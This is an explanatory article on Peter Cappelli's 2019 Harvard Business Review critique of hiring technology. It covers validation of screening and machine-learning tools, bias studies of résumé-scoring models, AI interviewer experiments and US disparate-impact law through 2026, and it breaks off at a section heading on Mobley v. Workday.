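# Peter Cappelli's critique of hiring technology in "Your Approach to Hiring Is All Wrong"

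## What the article argues and what it responds to

*Your Approach to Hiring Is All Wrong* is an article by Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. It appeared in the May–June 2019 issue of *Harvard Business Review*. Cappelli argues that American employers hire more people and spend more on hiring than ever, but that most never check whether the people they hire do their jobs well. He directs much of his criticism at hiring technology, both software that filters applications by keyword and newer products, some built on AI, whose sellers promise to predict who will do well in a job.

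The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a US association for people who work in HR, reprinted the article on April 23, 2019. In June, Cappelli covered the same material in a Harvard Business Review podcast episode, *How to Fix Your Hiring Process* (2019). The publisher later included the article in the collection *HBR's 10 Must Reads on Talent*.

Cappelli was himself part of the HR profession he was criticizing, and had by then spent more than three decades at Wharton. He took his doctorate at Oxford in 1983, joined Wharton in 1985 and became director of its Center for Human Resources in 1990, according to the World Economic Forum's biographical page *Peter Cappelli*. He also writes a column for the trade magazine *HR Executive* and was elected a fellow of the National Academy of Human Resources, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Peter Cappelli*.

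### From promotion to outside hiring

Cappelli begins with how large corporations hired between the end of the Second World War and the 1970s. HR specialists first wrote a job analysis, which set out a job's tasks and the attributes a good candidate would need. They then worked out where the job stood in the organization and what it should pay. Applicants went through skills tests, reference checks, sometimes personality and IQ tests, and long interviews. Corporations used this process mainly for entry-level jobs, because they filled roughly 90% of their vacancies by promoting or moving current employees. Cappelli writes that by 2019 they filled a third or less this way.

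Cappelli had explained the decline of testing some years earlier in a piece for the US broadcaster PBS, *If Job Boards Don't Work, Why Do Companies Screen by Computer?* (Solman, 2012). He said that companies had stopped hiring for life, so they gained less from careful selection, and that the threat of discrimination suits pushed them toward informal methods, which left less of a record.

Hiring from outside spares a company the cost of training, but it means recruiting at nearly every level and looking for people who already do the same job elsewhere. Companies took on this harder task while cutting the staff who knew how to do it. According to the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 40% had outsourced much or all of their hiring to contractors. The contractors often use subcontractors in India and the Philippines, who search LinkedIn for "passive candidates" (people who are not looking for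 a new job), sometimes approach them, and negotiate the salary. The recruiters earn extra if they negotiate a lower salary. In companies that kept hiring in-house, managers largely had to work out for themselves what a vacant job required.

Outside vendors of hiring software and assessments took the place of the old testing departments. Their products draw on voice recognition, body language, social media and machine learning, "everything but tea leaves" in Cappelli's phrase. His main objection is that employers don't know whether any of these products lead to good hires. He writes that only about a third of US companies report monitoring this, and few of those do it carefully. He compares the rest to a marketing department that can tell the chief executive what a campaign cost and how long it took to launch, but hasn't looked at sales.

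In an interview that summer with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, he put the share at about 30% and attributed it to "a few surveys". He also gave a different account of what employers measure. In the article, only a minority track even the cost and speed of hiring, but in the interview he said those are exactly what most employers look at. Employers don't examine the quality of their hires in either account, but the problem shifts from measuring almost nothing to measuring the wrong things.

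### The figures and where they come from

As of 2019, employers spent an average of $4,129 per hire, filled 66 million jobs a year, and paid $20 billion to HR vendors, most of it for hiring. If that average held for all 66 million jobs, which is doubtful for casual and seasonal work, the total would be about $270 billion a year. Vendors' fees would then be a small part of the total, and employers should worry less about the price of a tool than about whom it leads them to hire.

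The cost per hire has gone up since. SHRM's 2025 benchmarking report put it at about $5,475 for non-executive roles, as cited in Recruiting News Network's *AI has broken hiring. Here’s how to fix it*. The two averages may not cover the same mix of jobs, so the size of the increase is approximate. But SHRM also reports that cost and time per hire rose over the three years in which generative AI spread through hiring.

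Cappelli names a source for some of his figures and not for others.

| Figure in the 2019 article | Source that Cappelli names |
|---|---|
| About 40% of US companies outsource much or all of their hiring | Korn Ferry |
| $4,129 average cost per hire | SHRM |
| 95% of hiring fills existing positions | Census Bureau and Bureau of Labor Statistics data |
| Outside hires need three years to match internal hires' performance | Matthew Bidwell |
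| Employers fill 11% of positions with people they targeted individually | Gerry Crispin and Chris Hoyt of CareerXroads |
| About 90% of vacancies once filled from within, a third or less now | None |
| About a third of companies monitor whether they hire good employees | None |
| 66 million jobs filled a year | None |
| $20 billion a year spent on HR vendors | None |

The argument depends mostly on the claims that internal promotion has collapsed and that employers fail to monitor the results of their hiring. A reader cannot trace either claim to a source. Magazine articles don't carry footnotes, though, and a figure without a named source may still be sound.

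Citing LinkedIn, Cappelli writes that up to 48% of hires come through employee referrals. The same figure appears in a box accompanying the article, which lists the top channels for quality hires from a 2017 survey of 3,973 hiring decision-makers. The five percentages in the box add up to 196%, so they cannot be shares of hires. They look like shares of respondents who named each channel. If the 48% in the text comes from the same survey, Cappelli has misread it.

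Parts of his account of passive candidates are also hard to reconcile. He cites census data that most people who took a new job in the previous year had not been searching for one, and adds that "Somebody came and got them." Yet by the CareerXroads estimate, employers fill only 11% of positions with people they targeted individually. Both can be true if friends and former colleagues approached most of these people about the jobs. In that case, recruiters who poach from other companies account for much less of the hiring than his opening pages suggest.

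### Why Cappelli blames retention

Cappelli argues that employers, who complain that hiring is difficult, do too much of it because their employees keep leaving. He calls "drastically poor retention" the root cause of most hiring, and he told Knowledge at Wharton that employers are like people in a sinking boat who complain about the size of the bucket and ignore the hole. About 95% of hiring fills existing positions, and most of those are vacant because someone quit. LinkedIn data indicates that career advancement is the most common reason people consider another employer. A company that stops promoting its own employees therefore loses them to competitors, hires replacements from those competitors, and gives the replacements the same reason to leave.

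The evidence supports part of this argument. The 95% figure shows that most hiring is replacement, but that would be true in any economy where the number of jobs grows slowly compared with the number of people who change them, so it is little help in judging whether turnover is too high. Cappelli also doesn't offer a study that traces departures to the lack of promotion. He writes that the two are "surely related", which is a fair inference from what job seekers report, but only an inference. He also concedes that some people are worth more to another employer and that a company can't keep everybody.

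Cappelli has better evidence for his claim that outside hiring is expensive. His Wharton colleague Matthew Bidwell compared people hired from outside with people promoted into the same jobs. He found that the outside hires took three years to perform as well as the people promoted, who took seven years to earn as much as the outside hires. The employer therefore pays outside hires more for seven years, and gets weaker work from them for the first three. Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton that the direct costs of hiring are trivial compared with these costs.

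Cappelli gives Bidwell's finding one sentence and does not say what kind of company or how many people it covers, so the exact number of years may not apply to other employers. An internal promotion also leaves a lower-level job to fill. Cappelli argues that a company that isn't growing fast but fills most of its openings from outside should ask why, not that outside hiring is always a mistake.

### Screening software, machine learning and validation

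Cappelli discusses technology only after this, when he turns to the selection of candidates. He considers two quite different kinds of software.

Applicant-tracking software stores and filters applications. The kind Cappelli describes looks for keywords that the hiring manager has chosen and makes a yes-or-no decision on each. Long lists of requirements make such a filter much stricter than it looks. If a manager lists ten requirements, and half of all applicants meet any given one, independently of the others, fewer than one applicant in a thousand will meet all ten. Employers receive about 50 applications per job, according to an estimate Cappelli gave Knowledge at Wharton, so most likely nobody would pass. Recruiters used to talk managers out of such long lists, but many companies have let those recruiters go.

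To build a machine learning model, the vendor collects data on a company's present employees, including some measure of who does well, and a program searches for attributes that the good performers share, so nobody writes the list. The program then scores applicants by those attributes. In *A Brave New World of Human Resources Research*, Nyberg, Schleicher and colleagues (2025), a group of 17 that includes Cappelli, point out that such a prediction is not an explanation. For example, a model may find that people who live far from the office quit sooner without identifying the reason.

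Cappelli gives that example in his article as a point in favor of machine learning. He writes that psychologists tend to study the attributes that interest them, such as personality, and had never thought to ask about commuting distance. He thinks the models can find strong predictors that people have missed, though he also expects them to reproduce the bias in a company's past decisions. But his evidence that they can find such predictors is thin, because the commuting result came from Evolv, a workforce analytics company, and concerns who stays in a job, not who does it well.

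Employers can find out whether either kind of tool works by validating it, which means checking whether its scores predict how well people later do the job. Say a company tests 300 applicants and hires 100 of them. A year later it asks supervisors to rate those 100 and compares the ratings with the original scores. Psychologists call the correlation between the two the validity coefficient, written r. It is 0 when the scores predict nothing and 1 when they predict performance perfectly. SHRM now recommends this kind of comparison to employers that use AI hiring tools. SIOP, the professional society of organizational psychologists, takes a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence in Talent Assessment and Selection* (2024), which describes the issues in the society's 2018 principles for validating selection procedures as still "highly relevant" to AI. Cappelli criticizes the vendors of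 hiring tools, saying that few of them have validated their products.

### Cappelli before and after 2019

Cappelli's complaint about screening software goes back to his 2012 book, *Why Good People Can't Get Jobs*. Employers said they could not find skilled workers, and Cappelli replied that many had set up computer systems that rejected qualified people. He was more hopeful then about "big data". In the PBS piece he described data mining as a real improvement on keyword filters and managers' instincts because it starts from what predicts performance in practice, but he warned that even the best statistical relationships account for only a small part of why people succeed. By 2019, when vendors were selling data mining widely, he was less hopeful about it, mainly because so few of them could show results.

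Cappelli's 2023 book, *Our Least Important Asset*, looks for higher-level causes in how financial accounting shapes decisions about employees. This bears on the 2019 article's puzzle of why companies would keep hiring from outside if it costs them so much. Part of his answer then was that outside hiring saves the expense of training.

Cappelli's recent statements on AI in hiring mostly extend his older argument. Nyberg and colleagues drew on a spring 2024 meeting with 37 chief HR officers, most of them from Fortune 500 companies. Many of the companies there were avoiding generative AI for selecting candidates until regulators gave clearer guidance. Nyberg and colleagues argue in their review that employers are responsible for decisions about people even when a vendor supplied the tool, and that they should monitor the results for bias afterwards. They also warn against comparing AI with an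 idealized human recruiter, a point largely missing from the 2019 article.

Cappelli has also discussed AI and hiring on the podcast Using AI at Work. The undated episode notes list, among other topics, why prediction and decision-making should stay in human hands. That view fits poorly with research he cited in 2019, in which managers who overrode test results or weighed the evidence their own way chose worse candidates. The notes are the host's summary, however, and Cappelli may have put it more carefully.

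By August 2026, Cappelli (2026) was arguing in *‘Cheating’ in hiring* that although AI was supposed to improve hiring decisions, its biggest effect so far may be to make cheating easier for applicants. He relies on figures from Aiseptor, a company that studies cheating, which reports that attempts doubled in a year and that more than 60% went undetected. Because the company is reporting on the problem it works on, its figures deserve the same caution that he urges on buyers of assessments. In 2019 he had already described candidates whose friends fed them answers from off camera during video interviews.

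OpenAI and Anthropic had put technologists and product managers in charge of HR, and Cappelli said in November 2026 that other companies would be wrong to copy them. They expect technologists to "sprinkle some pixie dust", he told Stoller (2026) in *Why engineers make risky CEOs, according to one Wharton professor*. In his view, engineers tend to treat management as optimization, which can lead them to cut jobs when the company should be developing its existing staff. He did not rule technologists out, but suggested that they first do a rotation in an HR team.

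## Whether the tools predict job performance

Cappelli's complaint that few vendors have validated their tools applies more to machine learning models than to keyword filters, which aren't designed to predict job performance.

### Keyword filters

A keyword filter checks applicants only against the manager's list of requirements and uses no information about how earlier hires turned out. In the article that SHRM reprinted, Cappelli writes that he had found companies adding requirements until virtually no applicant met them all.

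Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, later found the same thing on a larger scale. For a 2021 report, his team and the consultancy Accenture surveyed 8,000 job applicants and 2,250 hiring managers in the US, Germany and Britain. According to Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face*, filters had rejected nurses for lacking programming experience when the job only required them to use a computer. Some advertisements for retail clerks asked for an average of 30 skills, although Fuller says four or five attributes correlate with success. About half of US employers automatically excluded anyone who had been out of work for more than six months.

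Fuller, like Cappelli, blames the requirements employers set rather than the code. But a survey can't show how the rejected applicants would have performed, so nobody knows how much employers lose by using these filters.

Some newer software compares the content of a résumé with the job description instead of looking for exact words. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, considers this far superior to keyword matching but notes that validation studies of it are rare. Most vendors recommend using the match only to decide which applications to read first, but in practice this may differ little from using it to reject applicants. A job posting at a large US company draws about 250 applications, by the Harvard team's estimate, and if the recruiter stops reading after 30, the software has in effect rejected the other 220.

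### How a predictive tool produces a score

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes how a vendor builds a tool for a particular employer. The employer first defines a good employee, perhaps as someone with high sales, good appraisals or a long stay in the job. Its current employees then take the vendor's assessment, which may be a questionnaire, a computer game or a recorded video interview, and their responses become the data for the model. Applicants later take the same assessment.

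Campion gives a simplified example of how a program might predict who will quit. It might check whether an applicant has relevant experience, then whether all of it was with one employer, then whether the applicant stayed there long. Each yes lowers the predicted chance of quitting. A real model may combine hundreds of such sequences, each with many branches.

Cappelli told Knowledge at Wharton that hiring managers used to see perhaps five separate scores, for IQ, personality, interviews and so on, and could explain why one candidate ranked above another. A machine learning model gives them a single score, and it is hard to tell what produced it. He acknowledged that this score might well be the better predictor. Cappelli (2018) had made a stronger claim in *Harnessing the Transparency of Hiring Algorithms*, writing that such an algorithm "will predict outcomes better than anything we've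 seen before." So when he complained a few months later that vendors lacked evidence, he was not objecting to the method itself.

A program that searches thousands of attributes in data on only a few hundred employees will find some patterns that exist by chance and won't hold for new applicants. Developers therefore have to test a model on people whose data they didn't use to build it. Even then, they only have data on people the company hired, so they can't tell how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

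Many models don't learn from job performance. Campion writes that when employers want software to score applications in place of recruiters, they usually train it on recruiters' past scores or decisions. Those decisions may be poor. A recruiter who skims 100 applications to find five people to interview has barely considered the other 95, but the program is trained on all 100 decisions as if they were correct. Its results can closely match recruiters' decisions and be no better than those decisions at picking good employees.

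Zhao and Wei (2026) give a similar warning in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on AI recruitment. They write that higher accuracy on a company's stored data does not prove better hiring or better job performance. A vendor's claim that its tool is 90% accurate means little until the vendor explains what the tool is accurate about.

### Three complaints about validation

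Cappelli makes three complaints about validation without separating them. He says that few vendors have ever compared their tools' scores with job performance, and that buyers don't get to see such comparisons. He also says that a comparison from another company isn't enough, and that employers need one based on their own applicants and hires.

Cappelli's complaint about disclosure has the best support. Raghavan and colleagues started with 322 recruiting companies and kept the 18 that had English-language websites and clearly offered predictive assessments for screening applicants. In April 2019, just as Cappelli's article was coming out, they searched all 18 websites, including white papers and webinars. They recorded no information about validation for 13 vendors. ActiView and Plum.io claimed to have validated their tools, Koru gave some description, and pymetrics offered a small case study.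 Only Good&Co had published several studies, but it had no similar evidence for the algorithm it used to recommend candidates on "culture fit". Fifteen of the 18 vendors said something about bias. Some of these companies may publish more today.

A vendor that publishes nothing may still have validated its product. Raghavan and colleagues chose not to request demonstrations and acknowledged that vendors might be doing more than they disclosed. Raghavan told Communications of the ACM that vendors have no obligation to release validity studies and treat their models as intellectual property, but that pressure from clients might get them to share more. Cappelli may be right that few vendors have validated their products, but he names no source, and the vendors' websites aren't enough to tell.

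Later research shows that the method can work. Campion counts nearly 20 studies in leading journals since 2016. In some, researchers used machine learning to predict supervisors' ratings of managers, technical professionals and call center workers, or to predict which schoolteachers would leave. The predictions of job performance were about as good as those from mental ability tests, for which Campion gives a validity coefficient of about 0.20, or 0.40 after statistical corrections. Such corrections typically allow for errors in supervisors' ratings and for the lack of performance data on applicants who weren't hired.

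The evidence is better for some kinds of tools than for others. Researchers have built models that infer personality from what candidates write or say. The results correlate with personality questionnaires, but nobody has yet shown that they predict job performance. Facial features seem to add little.

Campion advocates machine learning in hiring and helped write some of the studies he reviews. Researchers are also more likely to publish when a tool works, and they probably have better data than a typical vendor. His review is good evidence that machine learning can predict performance, but a buyer can't assume that a particular product does.

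Cappelli overstated his complaint about local evidence when he told Knowledge at Wharton that vendors' algorithms are "never built on your own data". Eight of the 18 vendors used data from the client's own employees, and his article describes vendors doing this. But building a tool on an employer's data doesn't validate it there. That requires checking how well the scores predict the performance of people the employer hires afterwards.

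The complaint may apply to more buyers now than it did in 2019. Campion writes that vendors are bringing out many generic products, which need no data from the buyer and won't predict as well as a model made for one organization. An employer can also ask a large language model to rate résumés without any data on past employees, but the employer still needs performance data to find out whether the tool works.

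### How many hires a validation needs

Scores that have a correlation of 0.2 with job performance account for only 4% of the variation in performance, but how much they improve hiring also depends on how selective the employer can be. Suppose half of all applicants would succeed in the job, and scores and performance both follow a bell curve. With a useless tool, 50 of every 100 hires succeed. If the employer hires only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, a tool with a correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 57, and one with a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 71. An employer that has to hire half of its applicants gains much less.

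| Correlation between scores and performance (r) | Successes per 100 hires if the employer takes the top tenth | Successes per 100 hires if it takes the top half | Hires needed to detect the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | n/a |
| 0.1 | 57 | 53 | 783 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 56 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 60 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 78 | 63 | 47 |

The last column gives the number of hires an employer needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% threshold. With fewer hires, luck can easily hide a real relationship or create a false one, so the employer might throw out a useful tool or keep a useless one. For a correlation of 0.2, the employer needs about 194 hires, more than many employers make for one job over several years. An employer that compares scores and ratings for 100 hires has only about an even chance of detecting that correlation. With 50 hires, the chance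 falls to 28%, and the measured correlation could easily fall anywhere between about -0.1 and 0.45.

The employer needs even more hires to test a tool if it has already used the scores to choose them, because the hires then all have similar, high scores. If it hired only the top tenth, a tool with a correlation of 0.2 among all applicants would show a correlation of about 0.08 among the hires, and the employer would need roughly 1,100 of them to detect it. It could avoid this by testing all applicants, hiring for a while without looking at the scores, and later comparing the scores with performance, but it would be paying for a tool it wasn't using to hire during that time.

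Cappelli is right that evidence from one company may not carry over to another, because jobs and applicants differ. But a company that hires 20 people a year for a job would need almost ten years to reach 194 hires, and by then the job and the tool would both have changed. Raghavan and colleagues write that pooling data from several companies gives a more stable estimate, but one that may not fit the particular employer.

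A small employer will usually learn more from good evidence on similar jobs elsewhere than from its own 20 hires. It can also check, without a large sample, whether a test resembles the work, as a coding exercise does for a programmer. Cappelli's demand is much more reasonable for a call center or a retail chain that hires hundreds of people into the same job every year.

### Why employers rarely check

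In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Resources Management*, Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich (2019) name four problems with using data science in HR: the complexity of the work, small data sets, fairness and legal constraints, and employees' reactions to decisions by algorithm. The first two best explain why employers so rarely check whether their hiring methods predict job performance. Prasanna Tambe, also a Wharton professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that companies struggle to define a good employee, especially when so much work is done in teams. Advertisers can collect millions of clicks, he said, while an HR department studying turnover may have one data point per employee.

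Cappelli also said in the same interview that companies typically store performance records and applicant data separately, and tend to throw the applicant data out as soon as they hire somebody. After that, nobody can compare the original scores with later performance. In some companies, the person in charge of one set of data doesn't want to share it with another group.

This account is more sympathetic to employers than the one in *Harvard Business Review*. There, Cappelli reports that employers blame the difficulty of measuring performance, and replies that they are "making the perfect the enemy of the good". He writes that they could at least record who quits and who is often absent, and ask supervisors whether they would hire each employee again.

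Crude measures like these are better than nothing, and they may be enough to expose a very bad hiring practice. But errors in measuring performance make a tool look less predictive than it is. If half of the variation in supervisors' ratings is noise, a true correlation of 0.3 between a tool's scores and performance shows up as about 0.21, and the number of hires needed to detect it doubles from 85 to about 170.

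### Experiments with AI interviewers

Tambe and colleagues suggest that employers use randomized experiments more. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) have since run a large one on AI interviews, which they report in *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions on 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters, and applicants also took a test of language and analytical skills. Human recruiters then reviewed the interviews and test results and decided whom to hire.

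| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after one month, as a share of those who started | 82% | 82% |

The percentages in the first three rows are shares of all applicants in each group. Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month after starting. Jabarian and Henkel think this is because the AI collected more useful information. It covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for recruiters.

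More people in the AI group received offers, and more of those who accepted started work. Among people who started, the same share in both groups stayed for a month. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that AI-interviewed candidates who had accepted an offer and started the job were 6% more likely to stay, but in the paper that 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

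This is still a good result for the AI interviewer. The new hires were no more likely to leave early, which suggests that recruiters didn't make more offers simply by lowering their standards.

The results don't show that the AI interviews picked out better performers. The 2025 version of the paper used one-month retention as its main measure of a good match and did not report a direct measure of performance. Its closest evidence was the reasons people left. In both groups, the employer ended the job in about two out of five departures, mainly because of absences or failed performance checks. In the 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report "no decline in the productivity of hired workers". The AI interviews therefore filled more jobs with people who were no less productive, which is valuable to a recruiting firm.

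In the experiment, the AI gathered information and people made the decisions, so it also doesn't test the kind of product that Cappelli criticizes. The firm had no role in the analysis, though Brian Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position there after the study ended.

*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to testing a screening tool. An AI interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions, adds follow-ups, and writes a report on their skills for the recruiter. Recruiters who saw these reports chose people with weaker résumés but higher AI-rated skills. In a randomized experiment with almost 37,000 applicants, the AI interviews raised the pass rate in the final round by 20 percentage points. But only about a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it. It takes 30 to 40 minutes, so those who finished may already have been more motivated. The final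 round was also part of the selection process, so the pass rate doesn't show whether these candidates later did the job any better.

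## Bias and legal risk

A tool can predict job performance and still reject far more women than men. Cappelli expects this of machine learning in particular, because vendors build their models on people who did well in the past. In the article that SHRM reprinted, he writes that such a model "will almost certainly include white and male as key variables." If the vendor excludes race and sex from the data, he expects the model to use attributes associated with being a white man, such as playing rugby. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the courses people took in college could also stand in for gender.

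### How a model comes to favor one group

Whether this happens depends on how the company rated its employees as well as on who they are. Suppose a company has 900 men and 100 women, and supervisors rate 30% of each group as top performers. Then 270 of the 300 top performers are men, but a man is no more likely than a woman to be one. A program that compares top performers with the other employees would give sex no weight. A program would favor men here only if the vendor looked at the top performers alone and treated whatever most of them had in common as a sign of talent.

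Now suppose the supervisors underrate women and give only 20 of the 100 a top rating. Men then have a 30% chance of a top rating and women 20%, so sex helps to predict the ratings. If the vendor removes sex as a predictor, playing rugby helps slightly to predict them instead. Say 180 of the men and 2 of the women play, and playing has no effect on anyone's rating. About 29.9% of the players will still have top ratings, compared with 28.8% of everyone else, because nearly all the players are men.

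That difference is tiny, so rugby alone would hardly matter. But a model with hundreds of attributes can combine many such weak clues, which together may reveal an applicant's sex quite reliably. Cappelli's "almost certainly" is too strong, because the model would learn a bias only if the ratings differed between groups, though he is right that removing race and sex from the data is not enough to prevent bias.

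Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental program on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers corrected for that word but couldn't be sure the program wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon gave up the project.

Cappelli offers commuting distance as a strong predictor of turnover, but he writes that asking about it "has problems" and doesn't name them. The most likely one is housing segregation. If an employer in a mostly white suburb prefers applicants who live nearby, it will tend to reject a larger share of Black applicants, even if long commutes do make people quit and no supervisor has rated anyone unfairly.

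### What studies of résumé screening have found

Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested something close to Cappelli's mechanism in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020). They built several screening models from past applications for professional services jobs at a Fortune 500 company, then compared the applicants each model would have chosen for interviews with those recruiters chose. A conventional model chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

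They also built a model that gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, often because the company had seen few people like them. Suppose one applicant's estimated chance of success is 15%, give or take 2 points, and another's is 10%, give or take 15. A conventional model would rank the first applicant higher, but the exploring model may choose the second, who could turn out to be much better, and the company learns something from the interview either way. Compared with the recruiters, this model also had a better hiring rate and selected a more diverse group.

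So Cappelli's warning holds for the conventional model, at least on race, but the bias came from a design choice that a vendor can change. The study measured success by whether the company hired the applicants, though, so it can't show who would have done the job best.

Large language models can introduce biases that don't come from the employer's own ratings. Researchers usually test for these biases by changing only the name on a résumé. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. The gaps amounted to a difference of roughly one to three percentage points in otherwise similar candidates' chances of being hired.

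Other researchers found a preference for both groups that Cappelli expected to be at a disadvantage. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added details to the models' prompts, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. Models that had shown little bias in simpler tests then favored Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. But in a 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found strong preferences for white and male names when they used a different type of language model to match résumés to job descriptions.

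Vendors have since moved to newer models, so the exact gaps matter less than the disagreement about which groups the tools favor. An employer has to check whom a tool selects, because it can't assume that the tool favors white men or that it doesn't.

### Can vendors fix it?

Vendors reply that they can find unequal results and correct them before an employer uses the model. According to Raghavan and colleagues, a vendor compares the rates at which a model would pass different groups. If the gap is too large, the vendor removes attributes that contribute to it and rebuilds the model. Several models may predict about equally well but pass different people, so the vendor can look for an accurate one with similar pass rates across groups. Human recruiters can't be corrected in the same way, because nobody can remove one bad habit and have the recruiter judge the same applicants again.

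Equal pass rates for men and women are a good answer to the claim that bias is unavoidable, but they don't show that the tool works, because a coin toss would produce them too. The vendor also has to change the model for everyone, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or setting different cutoffs by race or sex.

The usual target is the four-fifths guideline from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guideline is a rough test for adverse impact, which lawyers also call disparate impact: a markedly lower selection rate for one group than for another, whether or not anyone intended it.

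Suppose 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass a screening test. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. That is below four-fifths (0.80), so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio would reach 0.80 if five more women passed.

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
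| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | About 40% of the time |
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | About 4% of the time |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | Less than 1% of the time |

The ratio doesn't reflect the number of applicants, so the Guidelines allow agencies to disregard a low ratio based on only a few people. Agencies may also find adverse impact when the ratio is above 0.80 if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. A ratio of 0.70 isn't illegal in itself, but the employer may have to justify the test.

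### What the employer has to prove

In a box in the article, Cappelli writes that an employer's "only defense" is to show that its hiring practices predict who will be a good employee, and that no alternative would predict as well with less adverse impact. He adds that the employer must use data on its own applicants and hires, and that a vendor's evidence from elsewhere "is not sufficient."

Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, the applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." If the employer does, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Cappelli wrongly assigns this last step to the employer. He may have been thinking of the Uniform Guidelines, under which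 employers should look for suitable alternatives when they validate a test. Looking for alternatives is sensible preparation for a lawsuit, but the employer doesn't have to prove in court that none exists.

"Only defense" is also an overstatement. An employer can dispute the applicant's statistics or argue that something else caused the gap. The employer doesn't always need a statistical study, since the Guidelines also accept a test that closely resembles the work, such as a typing test for a typist.

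Cappelli is also too strict about local data. The Guidelines let an employer rely on a validation study from another company or a test publisher if the study clearly shows that the test is valid and the two jobs involve substantially the same major tasks. The study must also include evidence on whether the test is fair to the groups that make up a significant part of the employer's labor market, if such evidence exists or can reasonably be obtained. The Guidelines don't accept sales literature or testimonials as proof of validity.

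This matters most to small employers. But they can use a vendor's evidence only if the vendor shares it, and most of the vendors that Raghavan and colleagues checked had published none. So in practice, many buyers may be as exposed to legal risk as Cappelli says, even though he misstates the rule.

Cappelli is only partly right about which workers the law protects. He writes that workers have "special protections" unless they are white men under 40 without disabilities or work-related health problems. This is roughly true of age and disability, because the federal age law covers only people aged 40 and over and disability law protects people with disabilities. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, prohibits discrimination against anyone because of race or sex, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that this includes white workers.

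The Court removed a remaining obstacle in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. A lower court required her, as a member of a majority group, to show additional "background circumstances" suggesting that the employer discriminated against the majority. The justices unanimously rejected that requirement. *Ames* concerned intentional discrimination, so it doesn't settle how white men would fare with an adverse impact claim. Still, an employer whose software marks down men can't assume it is safe from their lawsuits.

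Cappelli makes age discrimination law sound more favorable to job applicants than it is. HR Dive reports that Workday, which sells hiring software, has pointed out in court that two federal appeals courts, the 7th and 11th Circuits, have held that applicants cannot bring adverse impact claims under that law. Where such claims are allowed, an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

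### The federal retreat

The federal government has been withdrawing from this area of law since January 2025. That month the EEOC took its guidance on AI and adverse impact off its website, and in April President Trump ordered agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports the office's argument that the guidelines create liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers toward decisions based on race. The office would treat selection procedures, including aptitude tests, as "presumptively job-related" and ask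 employers to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Under that standard, few employers would need the validation evidence that Cappelli calls their only defense. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the agency noted that rescission would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The Guidelines stay in place until a final rule takes effect. In July, the EEOC (2026) separately proposed to stop collecting its main workforce reports,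 which show the race and sex of employers' workers.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, objects to the retreat. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she writes that the test for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. This is very close to Cappelli's question about whether a tool works. If the legal pressure eases, employers lose one of their stronger reasons to check whether their tools work.

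### Mobley v. Workday

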